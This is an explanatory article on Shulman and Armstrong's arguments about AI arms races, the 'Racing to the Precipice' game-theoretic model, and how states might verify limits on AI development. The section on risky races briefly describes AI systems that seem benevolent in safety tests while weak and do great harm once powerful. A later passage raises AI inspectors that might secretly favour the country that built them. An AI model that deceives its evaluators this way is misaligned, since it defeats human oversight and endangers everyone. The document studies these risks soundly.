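# Carl Shulman on arms races, arms control and intelligence explosions

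## What did Shulman argue about a race to advanced AI?

Carl Shulman is a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) since the 2000s. Two of his short texts deal with arms races: a 2009 conference paper and a 2011 extended abstract written with Stuart Armstrong. Both discuss how states would behave if they came to believe that AI could soon improve itself, and whether an international agreement could restrain them. Both use the history of nuclear weapons as a comparison.

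An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise in AI capability that begins when AI systems can do AI research and design their own successors. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote about it in 1965. In the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* (Springer, 2012), Eden, Moor and colleagues describe a runaway reaction in which each generation of machines is more intelligent than the last and arrives more quickly. Many writers call this event "the singularity", though others use that word more loosely for any acceleration of technology.

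Scholars usually define *arms control* as cooperation between states, by tacit or explicit agreement, to limit the quality, quantity or use of weapons. The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* distinguishes it from disarmament by force, such as the United Nations imposed on Iraq in the 1990s. For AI the definition has to be somewhat broader, because states would have to limit a field of research that is mostly civilian. Here the term covers any agreement between states that limits the development, possession or use of a dangerous technology.

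### How the two texts came about

By 2009 several authors wanted governments to slow AI research through regulation. They feared that an intelligence explosion would happen too fast for people to deliberate about or supervise, and they wanted more time to make the machines safe. Some believers in the singularity answered that regulation would fail because if one jurisdiction held its researchers back, another would carry on. A few cited the failures of nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) gave reasons why human-level software, whether designed from scratch or made by emulating a human brain, is a different case from nuclear weapons.

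Shulman wrote the paper, which is under 1,900 words long, for the seventh European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP), in Barcelona in July 2009. The conference had a track on the singularity, and ECAP's *Call for Papers* invited work on the hazards of accelerating technology and ways to prevent them. Amnon Eden, the computer scientist who chaired the track, later co-edited *Singularity Hypotheses*. It is a reasonable guess that Shulman's paper was part of Eden's track, but the publication lists name only the conference.

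Sources disagree about who wrote the 2009 paper. The bibliographic entry that carries its abstract and Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* both list Shulman alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, credit Shulman and Armstrong. The double credit may come from confusion with the later text, which has almost the same title. But MIRI is the successor of the institute where Shulman worked, so its list deserves some weight.

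In April 2011 Shulman and Armstrong posted an extended abstract, *Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions*, on the website of the *Singularity Hypotheses* book project. Shulman gave his affiliation as the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, and Armstrong gave his as InhibOx, a drug-discovery company. They promised a full paper with a game-theoretic model of the race. That September, *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* (lukeprog, 2011), which predates Rice's list of the same title, still listed the full paper as forthcoming.

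The chapter seems never to have been published. Neither Shulman nor Armstrong wrote any of the Springer volume's twenty chapters. The closest in subject is James Miller's, on the incentives of a business that might bring about a singularity. Rice's timeline, which runs to 2022, lists no published version either. Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Shulman later modeled an AI race in a 2013 technical report, but the extended abstract remains the fullest statement of the argument about states, and the reasoning below comes from it.

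### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Shulman and Armstrong start from the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that even if humanity could set off an intelligence explosion, it might decide not to, or might slow the work down to reduce the risk. They argue that an arms race would weaken that restraint. If a lead in AI brings overwhelming military power, a state has reason to pursue research it knows is dangerous, for fear that a rival will gain the lead first.

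Nuclear weapons produced a race of this kind, and the world survived it. Shulman and Armstrong give three reasons why AI might differ:

- A small lead in research could produce an enormous gap in military power.
- Developing the technology could itself cause a catastrophe, before anyone used it in war.
- States would find an agreement harder to verify and harder to enforce.

They conclude that states would have more to gain from controlling AI than they had from controlling nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to do. The gain is larger because a state on the verge of an intelligence explosion would endanger every other state at once, through an accident or through the dominance that success would bring. The world can live with one more nuclear power, since deterrence is fairly stable and the existing nuclear states protect their allies.

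### From a small lead to lasting dominance

Shulman and Armstrong argued that the race is "winner-take-all", meaning that a small lead gives the leader lasting dominance over everyone else. They did not make this claim about drones and other automated weapons, which they thought would not upset the balance between major powers. A state that lags slightly in drone warfare can still deter an attack with older arms, including nuclear ones.

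Shulman and Armstrong thought the danger lay in faster invention. Suppose a government runs an AI version of the Manhattan Project and gains a few months or years of sole access to advanced AI. It uses those systems to design better ones, and then to do military research of every kind. Rivals who are only months behind may fall many generations behind in technology until they have intelligence explosions of their own. One generation of weapons seldom gives a decisive advantage over the previous one, but Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of many generations was much more likely to let the leader safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival.

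If AI makes research run 20 times faster, a leader with a six-month head start completes 0.5 × 20 = 10 years of ordinary progress before the rival's own intelligence explosion begins. The rival completes half a year of progress in that time, so the leader is 9.5 years ahead. If the rival then also runs at 20 times the old speed, the gap stops growing, and the rival reaches the leader's present position in a little under six months. Unless the leader's research keeps accelerating, it therefore has a limited time to use its advantage or stop the rival's project.

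Shulman and Armstrong used the first nuclear tests to judge whether leads of that length are realistic. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945, followed by the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The closest follower was therefore four years behind, even though Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Britain had formally taken part in the project. Without this help the delays would probably have been longer, which supports the idea that a government project can get well ahead. But the spying also suggests that a lead is hard to protect, since the most closely guarded secret of the war leaked to the state Washington would soon most want to keep it from.

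The United States lost its nuclear monopoly after four years. Shulman and Armstrong suggest that keeping it would have taken a great deal of resources and many lives. A leader in an intelligence explosion could make its monopoly permanent with far fewer resources and deaths. They mention lasting totalitarian rule as one possible result. Any state that doesn't trust its rivals with such power, or wants it for itself, has a strong incentive to advance AI research and bring the decisive systems under government control.

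That last expectation has not yet come true, since companies build the leading systems. A commenter on the 2011 post had already asked whether a corporate race deserved attention too. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay treats the companies' lead as temporary and quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that governments would "out-resource any private company" once they became serious. It allows for exceptions, such as an intelligence explosion that nobody saw coming or developers who stay hidden long enough, though it cites the 2009 paper for the point that better government surveillance makes hiding harder. The researchers' employer matters little to the winner-take-all argument, as long as a government can take exclusive control of their work before others have copied it.

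### How large would the speed-up be?

The argument fails if AI speeds up research only modestly, and critics doubt that the speed-up would be large. Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that defenders of the case for an intelligence explosion have not adequately supported the growth assumptions it rests on. He counts Chalmers among those defenders, and Shulman and Armstrong took their account of the explosion from Chalmers. They work out what would follow if research sped up, but they add no independent argument that a twentyfold speed-up, or any other, would occur.

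Physical limits also matter. Research consists partly of thinking, which more and faster AI systems can speed up, and partly of waiting: for experiments to finish, for factories to turn out parts, for compute (the processing power used to train and run AI systems) to become free. Computer engineers have a formula for such cases, known as Amdahl's law. If AI cannot hurry a share *f* of the work and does the rest *a* times faster, the overall speed-up is 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*a*). With *a* = 20, the six-month lead from the example shrinks quickly:

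| Share of the work that AI cannot hurry | Overall speed-up | Worth of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | 10 years |
| 10% | 6.9 times | 3.4 years |
| 20% | 4.2 times | 2.1 years |
| 50% | 1.9 times | 11 months |

Weapons development probably belongs in the lower rows, because somebody has to build and test the weapons. AI research may belong higher, because it needs compute but few factories of its own. So a leader could pull far ahead in AI but much less far ahead in missiles or submarines. The 2011 text does not treat this possibility separately.

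Recent measurements suggest that AI progress can change pace abruptly. The research organisation Epoch AI found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers introduced "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The exception was an index built on one coding test, WeirdML V2, which showed a steady trend. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers had not been training them for those conditions. Epoch AI links the acceleration to several changes that came within a few months of one another, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power spent on each answer. These changes in method make sudden jumps more believable, but such jumps can occur without any AI system designing its successor, and Shulman and Armstrong's argument requires that self-feeding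 process.

### How fast would rivals catch up?

Shulman and Armstrong knew that much depended on diffusion, the spread of technology from the leader to everyone else. In the full paper, they planned to weigh it against the speed of growth inside the leading project and to examine the Industrial Revolution's effect on military power as another historical case.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now give a rough measure of how soon a frontier capability becomes generally available. According to Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The difference in ability is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months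 on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. The longer figure is probably the better guide, since developers can tune a model to a public test.

Such short lags do not by themselves rule out a winner-take-all race, although they are much shorter than the four years that separated the American and Soviet bombs. Shulman and Armstrong assumed a lead of only a few months. If research ran at 20 times the normal speed, a four-month lag would equal almost seven years of ordinary research, and a ten-month lag almost seventeen. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep moving on to more valuable tasks. Diffusion of this kind narrows a lead without ending it. These comparisons also concern models that companies have released, and a government that kept its systems secret would give followers less to learn from.

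Theft is a more serious objection. In the historical example that Shulman and Armstrong chose, the Soviet Union stole bomb designs but still had to produce its own plutonium. A trained AI system is a set of files, so a thief with enough computers could use it almost at once, and one theft might wipe out a lead built up over years. To keep up afterwards, the thief would need comparable compute, because with a tenth of the leader's machines it could run only about a tenth as many copies. A winner-take-all race therefore requires either a large hardware advantage or very good security, which the Soviet thefts suggest is hard to achieve.

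### Could the leader disarm a nuclear rival?

Even if the speed-up is large and the secrets don't leak, the leader still faces an opponent with nuclear missiles. Shulman and Armstrong themselves say that older weapons are enough to deter a state with a modest technological edge, but they don't say how big the edge must be before deterrence fails. Ten years of extra research may well not be enough.

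*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the difficulties of disabling a rival's nuclear forces. A state can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks to protect them from a disabling cyberattack. Swarms of tiny drones might block missile launchers for a while, but they would be unlikely to reach all of them, and dozens of warheads could remain. The attacker would also have to finish before the rival noticed and struck first. IAPS concedes that an unexpected jump in capability, perhaps from a large algorithmic breakthrough, could catch China off guard, but thinks this would be surprising given fairly steady progress.

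pimpale argues the contrary case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* without assuming any exotic inventions. A disarming strike would depend on satellites that track every launcher, better weapons guidance, and missile defences in space to intercept any surviving missiles. Engineers already understand all of these. The obstacles are cost and slow development, and AI might remove both by automating most of the research and engineering and cutting unit prices by orders of magnitude. The defences matter most, because an attacker who can shoot down the last few missiles no longer needs a perfect first strike. Only the United States and China could plausibly attempt such a strike.

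This is a good answer to the claim that disarmament is technically impossible, but a weaker one on timing. Large satellite constellations take time to build and launch, and a rival can watch them go up. If the leader has a six-month head start but needs several years to deploy the satellites, the rival's own intelligence explosion will begin long before the shield is ready. The winner-take-all argument is strongest if AI speeds up manufacturing as well as research, or if the leader can use its first months to stop the rival's AI project by means short of nuclear war.

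Governments have an incentive to race even if none of this is settled, because they act on what they fear. They may also misjudge one another's progress. The Modern War Institute at West Point points out that American and British aircraft detected the secret Soviet nuclear test of 1949 by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, whereas the low-cost models of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised observers, much as the Sputnik satellite had in 1957. A government that cannot tell whether it is six months ahead or behind has reason to hurry either way.

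## Why would rivals take risks that endanger them all?

A government that fears falling behind has a reason to hurry, and Shulman and Armstrong thought that haste would greatly increase the risk of a catastrophe during development. More resources and better defences help with almost any goal, so AI systems with very different goals might seek both. Such a system could appear benevolent in safety tests while it was weak, then do great harm once it had more power.

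Shulman and Armstrong thought that, given plenty of time and a careful, centralised effort, developers could very probably avoid disaster by giving up the approaches that looked dangerous. An arms race might not allow that much caution. An accident would threaten all of humanity, but the benefits of being first would go to the winner, so each party accepts more risk than is good for everyone. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting in a way that leaves all of them worse off.

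In an invented example, two equally matched states value winning at 100, a rival's safe win at 40 and a disaster at 0. If both are careful, nothing goes wrong and each expects 70, the average of winning and losing. If one cuts corners on safety, its chance of winning rises to 70%, but its AI then has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. It expects 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 75, so it gains by cutting corners. Its careful rival now expects about 55, and can raise that to 63 by cutting corners too. In this prisoner's dilemma, both states cut corners and expect 63, though each would expect 70 if both were careful.

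### Where speed costs safety

The argument depends on a real trade-off between speed and safety. Shulman and Armstrong offered a "first-pass analysis" of where it might lie. With more computing power, a developer can run AI systems much faster than human thought, or run many copies of them. Either would speed up research, but people could no longer supervise the work in detail. At 20 times human speed, a system does eight hours of work in 24 minutes. Systems that make decisions at that pace also need very general decision-making methods, which makes their behaviour harder to predict and constrain.

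They added that the states with the most optimistic estimates of the risk, or the most cavalier attitudes to it, would be more likely to take the lead. Even if several equally able states make honest but imperfect estimates of the danger, the one with the lowest estimate will tend to move fastest, so the leader has probably underestimated the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the warning, and suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

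Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied how people behave in such a race. They paired participants, who chose in each round between a safe step of length 1 and an unsafe step of length 1.5. Unsafe steps paid more immediately, but they raised the risk that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players took unsafe steps about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general appetite for risk did not predict their choices.

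In a later, exploratory analysis, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would take an unsafe step. Players tended to answer an unsafe step with one of their own. They also tended to play less safely when they fell behind, though the statistical support for this was weaker. Winners had on average played less safely than losers, as Shulman and Armstrong would expect, but the rules made that likely because unsafe steps were longer. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. So the experiment is evidence that rivals provoke one another into haste, but it did not test whether people will take risks that endanger everyone.

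### The bomb that might have ignited the atmosphere

Scientists on the Manhattan Project considered whether a nuclear test could start a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere and destroy all human life. Informal calculations at the time suggested that this was extremely improbable, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller confirmed it in a formal report in 1946. Bombs had already been detonated by then, so, as Shulman and Armstrong point out, the report would have protected nobody if it had found the danger to be real.

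They concluded that we can learn relatively little from the episode about whether leaders would give up or delay a decisive military advantage to avoid a global catastrophe. The physicists thought the risk was tiny, so leaders never had to make that choice.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay so that scientists could do more calculations and tests, and that he and his colleagues stayed worried until the first atomic test was over. They attribute the decision to press on partly to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. These details suggest that rivalry can cut short a safety check, but they don't show how large a danger a government would knowingly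 accept.

### The race as a mathematical model

The 2011 abstract described a planned model in which the risk of catastrophe depended on the number of competitors, random noise in development times, how much speed a party gained by taking more risk, and how strongly each party wanted to be first with a safe AI. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published a model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the abstract of the version published in the journal *AI and Society*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) cautioned that the lessons depended on whether the results held in more realistic models.

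In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has three characteristics:

- **Capability (*c*)** is its skill at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
- **Safety (*s*)** is the level of precaution it chooses, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- **Enmity (*e*)** is how much it minds a rival's safe success compared with its own, from 0 to 1. All teams have the same enmity.

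Each team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

On this scale, enmity is the loss from a rival's victory divided by the loss from a disaster, with both losses measured against winning safely. A state that expects a disaster to mean extinction may therefore have low enmity even towards a bitter opponent, because extinction would be so much worse than defeat.

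Armstrong and colleagues kept the number of competitors from the 2011 plan, used enmity to represent the wish to be first, and turned the exchange rate between risk and speed into µ. If µ is large, teams differ so much in skill that skimping on safety gains them little, and if µ is small, corner-cutting decides the race. They mostly removed random noise. Capabilities are random, but once the teams have chosen their safety levels, the highest score wins for certain. They also added what the teams know about one another, which the plan had not mentioned.

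They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that every team knows every team's capability (public information), and that the best team leads the next by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up must cut its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning would then be worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking doesn't pay if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. At an enmity of 0.5, its safety doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

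If each team knows only its own capability, *x* (private information), a small cut in safety raises its chance of winning but makes any win more dangerous. The two effects balance when safety is *s* = *x* / (1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), again up to 1. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 1, safety is half of capability. The winner's capability averages 2/3, so its safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is 67%. With five teams, the winner's capability averages 5/6, but its safety is only a fifth of that, and the chance of disaster rises to 83%.

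Finally, the teams may not know even their own capability (no information). Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A small cut ε in safety then raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the danger in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), up to 1. The formulas give these chances of disaster:

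| µ | Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. But when information is private and µ is large, adding teams can make the race safer. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams but 1.3% with five, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner.

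The claim that careless parties tend to lead does not follow from the model. Its teams differ only in skill, and when each team knows only its own skill, the most skilled team wins and takes the most precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues later let states differ in how much they mind a disaster. In their model, a careful state takes fewer precautions against a careless rival than against another careful one, so one state's carelessness makes both less safe.

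### Does knowing more make the race more dangerous?

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* support only part of its best-known claim, that the danger grows the more teams know about one another's capabilities and their own. The race is never more dangerous with no information than with private or public information, but moving from private to public information can make it safer. With two teams, µ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, that move lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%. At the same enmity, public information is more dangerous than private only when µ is above about 1.67. At an enmity of 1, the two are equally dangerous up to µ = 1, and above that public information is more dangerous. In the body of the report, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that public information can be safer, but they leave this out of the abstract.

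Lower enmity helps more when information is public. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 then doubles the leader's safety, up to the maximum, but with private information it raises a team's safety by only a third in a two-team race. A large µ helps more when information is private. In that case a winner is dangerous only if its capability is low, which requires every team to have low capability, and this soon becomes rare as µ grows. With public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the runner-up is close behind, which stays fairly common.

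Emery-Xu and colleagues weakened the claim further by letting luck affect who wins. In their two-state model, a higher score improves a state's odds of winning without guaranteeing it, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how much the odds improve. The 2013 model is the extreme case in which the higher score always wins. In their main example, public information becomes the more dangerous condition only when decisiveness exceeds about 6, at which point a state 0.2 ahead in score wins about 77% of the time. In less decisive races, public information reduces the danger, partly because a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to cut corners.

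They illustrate both effects with examples from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the United States greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force and hurried to build its own. When it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Better information might have slowed that race. But the public launch of Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was ahead in a close contest, and it set off the space race. Past cases are easy to fit to a model, so these examples are weak evidence for it, but they do count against treating secrecy as generally safer.

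### Changing the game

In the 2013 model, each team chooses a safety level once. It cannot respond to a rival, punish it, strike a bargain or become more careful as the danger gets closer. Safety work always slows a team down in the model, but in practice an AI system that its owners can't rely on is less useful, so some safety work ought to help a team compete. Armstrong and colleagues called the model simple, suggested several refinements and mentioned agreements as a way out of the equilibrium.

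Whether rivals take such risks depends heavily on how bad they think a disaster would be. If the two states in the earlier example value a disaster at −100 instead of 0, a state facing a careful rival gets 68 by cutting corners and 70 by staying careful. If the rival cuts corners, doing the same is still better, by 53 to 48. The problem is then one of trust, because each state will be careful if it expects the other to be. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise rejects the view that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does.

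Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can each pause or race, where winning by racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. For equally matched states in a winner-take-all race with little technological uncertainty, their formulas imply that both race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it is more than about 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between these thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable.

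On the 2013 model's scale, the severe harm from a catastrophe amounts to lower enmity, about 0.4 at the lower threshold and 0.1 at the upper, though Roussel and colleagues present it as a departure from that model. Their larger changes are adding luck and making the choice between pausing and racing all-or-nothing.

Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only if it believes that holding back would reduce the risk. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the shared catastrophe cancels out of each rival's decision, so it doesn't affect what they choose. That is plausible where a state expects the danger to be the same whoever wins the race.

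Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate two motives for racing: the pull of the prize and the neglect of shared danger. In an illustrative scenario, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. Removing the contest for the prize closes over 90% of that gap if it is done before removing the neglect of shared danger, and 65% when averaged over both orders. Restraint by one company achieves much less than a common limit, because its rivals slow down only partly. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from another scenario, so the results are useful for comparing the two motives, not as forecasts.

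The results change more when rivals can respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster is possible only when the best AI is ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high, racing at all times is no longer stable, but the companies have a stable alternative in "pacing", which means keeping level with safety knowledge. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable. Both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about just by slowing down.

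Fudenberg and Koh also find that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a company that stops holding back can gain a longer lead before its rival reacts. This nearly reverses the 2013 claim about information. In a one-shot race, knowing that a rival is close gives a team a reason to cut corners, but in a continuing race, seeing the rival's progress also lets each side hold back on condition that the other does.

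Bargains can change what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) extends the 2013 model with a promise to share the winnings, which in effect lowers enmity. Stafford and Trager propose a different bargain in *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The follower gives up the dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal can be self-enforcing because the shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing. Cash payments may not have this effect, since the follower would fall further behind until the leader no longer needed to pay.

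When the prize is large, such a deal works only if the gap between the parties is moderate. A follower who is very close would rather try to win, and a leader who is far ahead has little to fear from a race. Stafford and Trager find that such a deal can hold even when monitoring is imperfect.

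## Could states verify and enforce limits on AI development?

An agreement between rivals lasts only if each can detect cheating in time and respond to it. Shulman and Armstrong thought both would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons, although the shared danger of an accident or of domination gave states more reason to try.

They saw several obstacles. AI has both civilian and military uses, and each small advance brings economic and humanitarian gains. Governments would have to give up those gains to reduce a risk that looked distant and unpredictable in 2011. The inputs are also hard to detect, because AI research could proceed with only skilled people and computing hardware, whereas a nuclear weapons programme needs rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment. Verification would therefore require "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of scientists and computers throughout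 each participating country. Punishment might also come too late. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that breaks a nuclear agreement, but a country that had secretly completed an intelligence explosion might be able to withstand them.

Shulman and Armstrong thought that an outright ban would need strong evidence of very high near-term risks. They saw more promise in an agreement that averted a race, allowed controlled development under stricter safety measures and shared the benefits among all powers. Governments would find this easier to accept than a ban, but it might be harder to police, because inspectors would have to tell permitted projects from forbidden ones instead of treating any large project as a violation. Goertzel and Pitt, two advocates of open-source AI, argued in 2012 that no clear line separates ordinary AI from general AI.

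### Searching for secret projects

Shulman suggested in a 2009 paper that AI might itself make an agreement easier to police. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of proposals, *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), states would gather data through mass surveillance and wiretapping, and early AI systems would search it for signs of forbidden AI projects. Human analysts could not read that much material.

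Such a system would also reveal almost everything else that people say and write. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite a warning that people would sabotage surveillance that was too invasive, and doubt that voters would accept it because of AI risk alone. It would also work better against companies than against secret state projects, which rivals fear most. A government can tap the phones of its own companies, but it is very unlikely to let a rival tap those of its weapons laboratories.

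The economist James Miller thought secret programmes would be so easy to run that most nations would break a treaty, even though all would be better off if everyone kept it. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic, because advanced research tends to need large investments that simpler surveillance might detect.

An online commenter also credits Shulman's paper with the idea of using lie detection, but the 2011 text does not mention it. Inspectors would question scientists and officials about secret work. This would disclose less than wiretapping if both sides agreed on the questions, but the test would have to be extremely accurate. If inspectors questioned 10,000 researchers, ten of whom worked on a secret project, a test that was right 95% of the time would flag nine or ten of the guilty and about 500 innocent people. A state could also keep its secret staff off the list of people to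 be questioned.

### Inspectors who can report only violations

Inspection has drawbacks even for a state that is complying with an arms control agreement. Coe and Vaynman, two scholars of the subject, argued in 2020 that such agreements are rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a state's security. An inspector in a military data centre might learn what the computers are for, how to attack them or how to steal the AI systems stored there.

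Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed using brain emulations as inspectors that could look at everything but disclose almost nothing. A brain emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the inspectors more broadly, as machine intelligences. In Shulman's proposal, each state would choose emulations whose loyalty it had tested exhaustively and contribute copies of them to a joint team. An open-source program would protect the team from tampering, and all its members could examine the same sensory feeds. Each member could raise the alarm independently, but only in public messages too short to hide a code. The operators would regularly restore the team to an earlier saved state, erasing what it had learned.

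Each state would have its own inspectors working alongside its rival's, so it would not have to trust the rival's inspectors. It would still have to trust the shared software and the machines that ran it. A host that controlled the cameras or data connections could give the whole team false information, and a state might instruct its own copies to raise a false alarm as a pretext for sanctions.

Present AI systems are poor substitutes for the emulations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out that nobody can predict with certainty how a model would act in situations unlike its training. A government therefore cannot be sure that an AI inspector doesn't secretly favour the country that built it. Such systems may be useful for sorting evidence that people then check, but letting people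 see the evidence gives up much of the secrecy that made the scheme attractive.

Besides visiting laboratories, Shulman's teams would "observe and test every member of the global citizenry" for violations. He acknowledged that a government could use that many loyal copies to uphold a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

### Enforcement by a leading power

According to the 2011 text, if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use it to enforce safety rules on everyone else. The world could then "go slow" on later, more dangerous steps without depending on mutual trust.

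This requires someone to win the race safely, which the race itself makes less likely. The winner would still have to find secret projects, though it could search for them without their owners' consent. It might also have little time before a rival caught up. And if the winner gets to write the rules, every state has another reason to try to win. Miller feared that a state that believed it was losing might launch a nuclear first strike, even if retaliation would kill most of its own people.

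Shulman and Armstrong did not explain who would restrain the enforcer, although they listed permanent totalitarianism among the dangers of a national monopoly. Shulman's joint teams would partly address this problem. If many powers joined, the arrangement could grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making authority at the highest level. Members could watch one another from inside the arrangement, but countries outside it would not have that protection.

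Without a dominant enforcer, states would have to rely on ordinary pressure such as sanctions. The 2009 paper suggested that leaders might cooperate more than usual because AI would be so destabilising. The physicist Mark Gubrud had argued that automation would instead make countries more self-reliant and cooperation much harder. If Gubrud is right, sanctions would also be less effective, because a country that can make what it needs at home has less to lose from them.

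### What inspectors can count

The claim that AI research leaves few visible traces is out of date. Frontier developers now train AI on thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that use a lot of electricity. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors can track new ones from the factory.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy roughly 29,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips for 100 days, if each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or 40% of its peak speed. Newer chips would reduce the number needed, but such a project would still be hard to hide in an ordinary office building.

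The treaty proposal from MIRI, which Scher and colleagues wrote, starts from these facts. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely. This is much closer to a ban than what Shulman and Armstrong favoured. Its main limits on hardware and training are:

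| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict enough to prevent developers from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. At the speed assumed above, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need 18 days to perform 10²² operations and almost five years to perform 10²⁴, so a cheat could not do much training on one small unmonitored cluster. Many such clusters working together would be a greater problem.

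To find existing chips, coalition members would combine supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power-consumption measurements, intelligence work, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Scher and colleagues reject voluntary declarations because each superpower would assume the other was hiding chips. Inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the machines to check whether the owners were training new systems or only running old ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this checking. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information, the risk that Coe and Vaynman emphasise.

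The coalition would also forbid research that would make general AI more capable or undermine verification. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. States would interview researchers and gather intelligence on them, and inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. So even a treaty built around chips needs some of the monitoring of scientists that the 2011 text expected, although this monitoring would focus on a small profession.

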